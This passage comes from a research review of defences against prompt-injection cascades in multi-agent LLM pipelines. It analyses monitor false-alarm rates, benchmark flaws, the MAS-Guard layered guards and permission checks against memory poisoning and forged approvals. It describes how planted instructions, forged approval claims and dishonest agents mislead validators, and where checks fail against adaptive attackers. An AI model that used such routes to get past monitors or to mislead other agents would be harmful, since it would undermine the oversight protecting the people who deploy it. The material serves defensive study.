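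More than three quarters of the scenarios in that comparison contain an attack (558, against 169 benign ones). With that mix, a monitor that caught 86.8% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate, as CASPIAN did on AutoGen, would be right about 98% of the time when it raised an alarm. A company would see far fewer attacks. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains one. In a million runs, the same monitor would produce:

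- 1,000 × 0.868 = 868 real alarms
- 999,000 × 0.05 = 49,950 false alarms

Only 868 of 50,818 alarms (1.7%) would be real, or about 58 false alarms for each real one. For PromptArmor, the best of the message filters, only 0.7% of alarms would be real. Rare attacks are therefore a problem for every monitor, however much it reads. A 5% false-alarm rate may be tolerable if an alarm only triggers an automatic second check, but not if it stops a payment.

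For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the monitor could flag only about one benign run in 1,150. A test with 169 benign scenarios is too small to show whether any detector achieves this. Even if a detector flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 1.8%, at the 95% confidence level. Demonstrating a rate of one in 1,150 would take about 3,450 benign runs with no false alarms.

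The small benign set also makes the 5% false-alarm rate uncertain. If Venkatesh and colleagues set a threshold for each framework, each threshold depended on the eight or nine highest-scoring benign runs. The false-alarm rate on new runs could then be from about 2% to 9%.

### Length as a shortcut

Scores on R-Judge, a benchmark of recorded agent runs, can mislead because a classifier can reach an AUROC of 0.940 from length alone. Hu and Wang found that this classifier did about 96% as well as one that read the full content. The length-only classifier still scored 0.895 on subject areas it hadn't been trained on, so the flaw isn't confined to one part of the benchmark.

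If attack and benign runs differ in length, a monitor that reads a whole run can use that difference to tell them apart, but a filter that reads one message can't. This can bias a comparison between wide and narrow views, because the wide view may score higher for a reason unrelated to cascades. When Hu and Wang made attack and benign runs equally long, the AUROC of their wider view fell from 0.775 to 0.671.

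On content alone, the wider view scored 0.618 and the single-step view scored 0.341, which Hu and Wang count as a net advantage of about 0.28. But 0.341 is below chance, and reversing the single-step ranking would give 0.659, slightly better than the wider view. Hu and Wang call the R-Judge result borderline after the correction.

It is unclear whether TAMAS and ACIArena have a similar flaw. Identifying which benchmark a trace came from would not help a detector much, because TAMAS supplied 54% of the attacks and 59% of the benign scenarios. A detector that used only that information would have an AUROC of about 0.53. An easy further test would be to run a classifier that uses only trace length on the 2,908 traces.

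### Fixed attacks and inconsistent figures

Venkatesh and colleagues did not test their detector, CASPIAN, against attackers who adapt to it, and they leave that to future work. The attacks in both benchmarks were fixed in advance, so CASPIAN's 86.8% and the filters' scores measure performance against attackers who weren't trying to evade them. An adaptive attacker could probably lower both, but nobody knows by how much.

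Some of the early-detection figures are also inconsistent. The paper's text gives a rate of 0.661 for LLM Debate under attacks through tools and memory, but its table gives 0.748 on TAMAS and 0.724 on ACIArena. The table lists 0.661 for a different framework (MetaGPT) and a different type of attack, so the figure in the text is probably a copying error.

The error matters because the text uses the figure to explain why LLM Debate is one of the two hardest frameworks for early detection. The table shows similar early detection rates for LLM Debate and CrewAI, between 0.72 and 0.80 on both. The paper also gives two incompatible overall detection rates for LLM Debate. CASPIAN still outperforms the message filters despite these problems, but another team should reproduce the results before anyone relies on the exact size of its lead.

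### Would a single agent have failed too?

A successful attack on several agents doesn't prove that their interaction caused the failure. The test that Yang and colleagues propose, rerunning the attack without the interaction, can have three outcomes. In the purchasing company, one agent could handle the whole order:

| Without the interaction, the failure | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Persists largely unchanged | Inherited | One agent pays the false account just as often |
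| Becomes rarer or smaller | Amplified | One agent pays it sometimes, three agents much more often |
| Disappears | Composition-induced | One agent always rejects the number, but three agents pay |

The result affects which defence makes sense. If a single agent would have paid just as often, a good check on the supplier's document may be enough. If the failure appears only when agents work together, a check on one of them could miss it.

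Replacing three agents with one also changes other things. The single agent sees all the evidence at once, and it might be more careful as a result or might lose track of the task. Yang and colleagues recommend changing one aspect of a system at a time where possible. For example, the company could withhold only the researcher's note.

Some failures, like collusion, can't occur with a single agent. For these, Yang and colleagues would keep the system and vary the relation under study, such as who can send messages to whom.

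An audit of 44 works whose main contribution is evaluating the security of multi-agent systems found that 21 examined failures a single agent could also have had, but only six of those ran a single agent for comparison. Thirty-six works examined failures with no meaningful single-agent counterpart, and 12 of those varied the relation between the agents. The counts overlap because some works studied both kinds of failure. Most of this literature therefore shows that attacks succeed in multi-agent systems, but not that they succeed because the agents interact.

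Thirteen of the 44 audited works calculated an attack success rate, but they counted different events, so their rates can't be compared. Twenty recorded full traces, but only one of those works reconstructed which events depended on which. In 42 works, the set of agents stayed fixed during a run, so the results provide little evidence about systems that agents can join or leave.

A better-controlled study, cited by Yang and colleagues, tested fragments of "conjunctive" prompt attacks separately and together, which isolated the effect of combining them. Hu and Wang's test bed is similarly controlled. The evidence is therefore better for harm assembled from separate pieces than for the spread of a false claim among honest agents.

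### Single-event checks that know the agents' roles

Kachuee and colleagues at Oracle built a set of guards called MAS-Guard. One part is a local layer inside each agent, where a language model checks for instructions planted in the user's request, instructions planted in a tool's output, and tool calls that would make changes the user's request doesn't support.

A second layer covers the system as a whole. The system's owner writes a charter for each agent stating its role, what it may send and receive, and what it may do. Ordinary code checks fixed rules, such as whether the agent that queries a database may contact the email service directly. A language model checks whether the content of a message fits the charters of its sender and receiver. If a check finds a violation, the system can give the agent feedback, ask the user to confirm, or block the event. When checks disagree, the strictest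 response applies.

The researchers tested MAS-Guard with three agent models on six benchmarks. Each cell gives the attack success rate without a guard and then with MAS-Guard:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6-Terra | Muse-Glimmer-30B | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACIArena | 24.0% → 11.0% | 40.0% → 7.9% | 58.1% → 26.6% |
| TAMAS | 7.6% → 2.5% | 15.2% → 5.6% | 33.2% → 8.5% |
| AgentLeak | 23.1% → 5.0% | 24.9% → 3.8% | 42.8% → 17.0% |
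| OmniLeak | 0.1% → 0.0% | 0.1% → 0.1% | 16.3% → 0.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 44.6% → 13.2% | 43.4% → 11.9% | 70.8% → 13.8% |
| OverThink | 34.5% → 0.0% | 36.6% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Overall | 27.1% → 4.8% | 30.6% → 4.2% | 30.9% → 8.8% |

The overall reductions are 82.3%, 86.3% and 71.5%. These averages overstate the reduction for multi-agent systems, because 3,594 of the 6,615 attack cases come from Agent Security Bench and OverThink, which test single agents. With GPT-5.6-Terra, attack success fell by 88% on those two benchmarks and by 64% on the other four combined. The averages also combine different measures. For example, OmniLeak scores how much data an attack exposes, while OverThink counts attacks that make a model do unnecessary reasoning.

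The choice of agent model mattered about as much as the guard. On ACIArena, Grok-4.3 with MAS-Guard was still slightly more vulnerable than GPT-5.6-Terra without it.

### How much each layer contributes

Kachuee and colleagues also switched layers on and off, using GPT-5.6-Terra. The semantic checks compare a message's content with the charters.

| Active layers | ACIArena | TAMAS | AgentLeak | Agent Security Bench | OverThink | Overall |
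|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 7.6% | 23.1% | 44.6% | 34.5% | 27.1% |
| Local only | 23.8% | 5.9% | 10.2% | 15.0% | 0.0% | 7.8% |
| Local and semantic | 12.0% | 2.3% | 4.4% | 14.2% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| All | 11.0% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 13.2% | 0.0% | 4.8% |

The local checks alone account for 19.3 of the 22.3 percentage points by which MAS-Guard lowers the overall rate. Single-event checks are therefore useful, despite what CASPIAN's comparison might suggest. They work very well on attacks against a single agent, and they more than halve the leaks even in AgentLeak, which involves several agents.

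On ACIArena, the local checks made no measurable difference, and the small improvement on TAMAS is within the margin of error. Both results support the finding of Venkatesh and colleagues, with a different model, different checks and a different measure of success. Kachuee and colleagues' test of LlamaFirewall, the set of guardrails that includes Prompt Guard 2, also supports it. With LlamaFirewall in place, attack success on ACIArena was 22.7%, 39.5% and 58.1% for the three models, almost the same as without a guard.

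However, the three local checks cover user requests, tool outputs and tool calls. None targets the messages between agents, through which injections spread in ACIArena. The checks may have failed there partly because they examined the wrong events, so their failure doesn't prove that the messages contained nothing to find.

The semantic checks are evidence that single messages did contain something to detect. Like a filter, these checks judge one message at a time, but they also know the sender's and receiver's roles. Without the local layer, they still kept attack success to about 12% on ACIArena and 2% on TAMAS. In a TAMAS example from education, an agent's task was to prepare a quiz for one student, but the request grew to include all students' individual records. The local layer and the fixed rules allowed it, but the semantic check blocked it because the charter didn't cover that access.

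A teacher's assistant might have a good reason to read every student's record, so a monitor can't tell from the text of the request alone whether it is legitimate. The charter provides the missing information without requiring the monitor to read the rest of the run. Used alone, the fixed rules lowered the overall rate only from 27.1% to 26.4%, presumably because most of the attacks used permitted routes.

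Part of this success may depend on how well the charters fit the benchmarks. GPT-5.6-Sol, another OpenAI model, wrote them from each benchmark's documentation and from sample cases separate from the test. A company would have to write its own charters and update them as its work changes. The researchers haven't published the exact prompts for their guards, because attackers could use a guard's feedback to improve their attacks. This is reasonable, but it makes the results harder to reproduce.

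MAS-Guard slightly lowered the average score on benign tasks, from 50.0% to 48.4% with GPT-5.6-Terra and by about half a point with the other two models. But Kachuee and colleagues didn't measure how much legitimate work the agents finish during an attack. On TAMAS, unguarded agents running on GPT-5.6-Terra made only 18.7% of the tool calls that the benign tasks required. Agents that fail so often at the user's tasks may also fail at the attacker's, which could explain part of the low attack success there.

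### A permission check on the final action

A company that can't tell whether a cascade has misled its validator can still limit the harm by restricting what the validator's approval allows. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, using four components much like those of the purchasing company. A supervisor, which is ordinary software without an LLM, passes each task to a researcher, a validator and an executor. The executor can change a database of 1,000 email records.

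Before the executor acts, a permission check requires a signed token that is valid once and only for that task. It then checks whether a policy allows the proposed action on the data involved. The policy check never reads the documents the researcher found, so their wording can't affect it.

The researchers wrote 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, and ran each three times under every main condition. They used two attacks. In the first, which they call memory poisoning, a routine that forges approvals replaces the validator and also holds the key for signing tokens. In the second, the validator is genuine, but the researcher agent retrieves a document claiming that someone has already approved the task.

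| Attack | Permission check | Unsafe tasks executed | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | Off | 100% | 0% |
| Memory poisoning | On | 0% | 0% |
| Forged approval in a document | Off | 0% | 59.3% |
| Forged approval in a document | On | 0% | 49.1% |

Those runs had no real validator and no other check between the forged approval and the executor, so every unsafe task was bound to go through. The 100% therefore doesn't measure how easily a poisoned memory misleads a validator.

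The 0% was almost as predictable, because the policy in the main experiment contained the correct answer for every task. The result shows only that the check enforced the policy. Safin and colleagues repeated the test with a list of permitted actions and data that they wrote by hand without using those answers. This list also stopped every unsafe action, but the same group had written the tasks. The experiment shows that a system can contain a completely compromised validator if its policy is right. It doesn't show whether a company could write such a policy for thousands of varied tasks.

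A further test, run once on the 60 tasks, tried the two parts of the check, the token and the policy, separately. Against an attacker with the signing key, the token alone gave no protection, while the policy alone stopped every attack. A valid signature shows that someone with the key approved the action, but not that the action is allowed.

With the forged document, the genuine validator never approved an unsafe task, even when the permission check was off. Instead, the suspicious claim led it to reject about half of the safe tasks as well. The attacker couldn't get a forbidden action carried out but could still stop much of the company's work. A permission check can't help with this, because it can only refuse what the validator has approved. (The fall from 59.3% to 49.1% is probably chance. The 95% interval for the lower figure runs from 28% to 70%.)

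Safin and colleagues reduced these false alarms by adding an "observer", a language model that removes claims of prior approval from the researcher's summary before the validator reads it. The share of safe tasks blocked fell from 49.1% to 7.4%. With the observer, the validator approved three of the 72 unsafe tasks (4.2%), but the permission check stopped all three.

The observer is a check on a single message, yet it removed the planted claim in 97.2% of the attacked runs. The researchers attribute its success to how blatant the claim was, and they warn against expecting the same result with an attacker who adapts. The planted message looked wrong, unlike the honest-sounding confirmation of a false bank account.

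### Where prevention fails

The permission check also examines a single event, the proposed action. Because it doesn't depend on whether the earlier messages were honest, it can stop a cascade that a message filter misses. A rule against paying unconfirmed accounts would work whether the false account number came from an attacker, a copying error or three agents that agreed with one another.

FIDES, a defence that Kachuee and colleagues used for comparison, is further evidence that a system can prevent attacks without recognising them. It keeps untrusted content away from the part of the system that plans what to do. On ACIArena, it kept attack success between 1.0% and 1.3% with all three models, far lower than with MAS-Guard. On TAMAS, it gave no consistent benefit, and with Muse-Glimmer-30B attack success rose from 15.2% to 23.9%. This may be because some TAMAS attacks come from dishonest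 agents inside the system. FIDES also reduced the benign work completed across the six benchmarks by more than the researchers' limit.

A permission rule protects only against the problems its author thought to cover. The policy in the four-agent experiment receives the type of action and the data the action affects. If the purchasing company's policy only required the executor to pay approved suppliers, it would allow a payment to the false account, because the supplier is approved and only the account number is wrong.

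The check must also cover every route to the action. Kachuee and colleagues assume they can trust and observe the software that connects the agents. If one of the agents is an outside service, they can check only its inputs and outputs. The service may already have acted by the time a harmful result appears, and these checks can't undo what it did.

Blocking the payment also leaves the false note in memory, where another system without the same rule may read it later. To clean up, the company has to know that a false claim has spread and where it went, so it still needs a way to recognise the cascade.

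A permission check helps least when the harm is a false conclusion. Suppose the company asks its agents whether a new supplier is financially sound. One agent reads a planted report, the others repeat its claim, and all of them recommend the supplier. A manager then signs a five-year contract. The agents did nothing a permission check would block, since the company wants them to read, discuss and write. The company could require a person to review every recommendation, but the agents' agreement could mislead the reviewer too.
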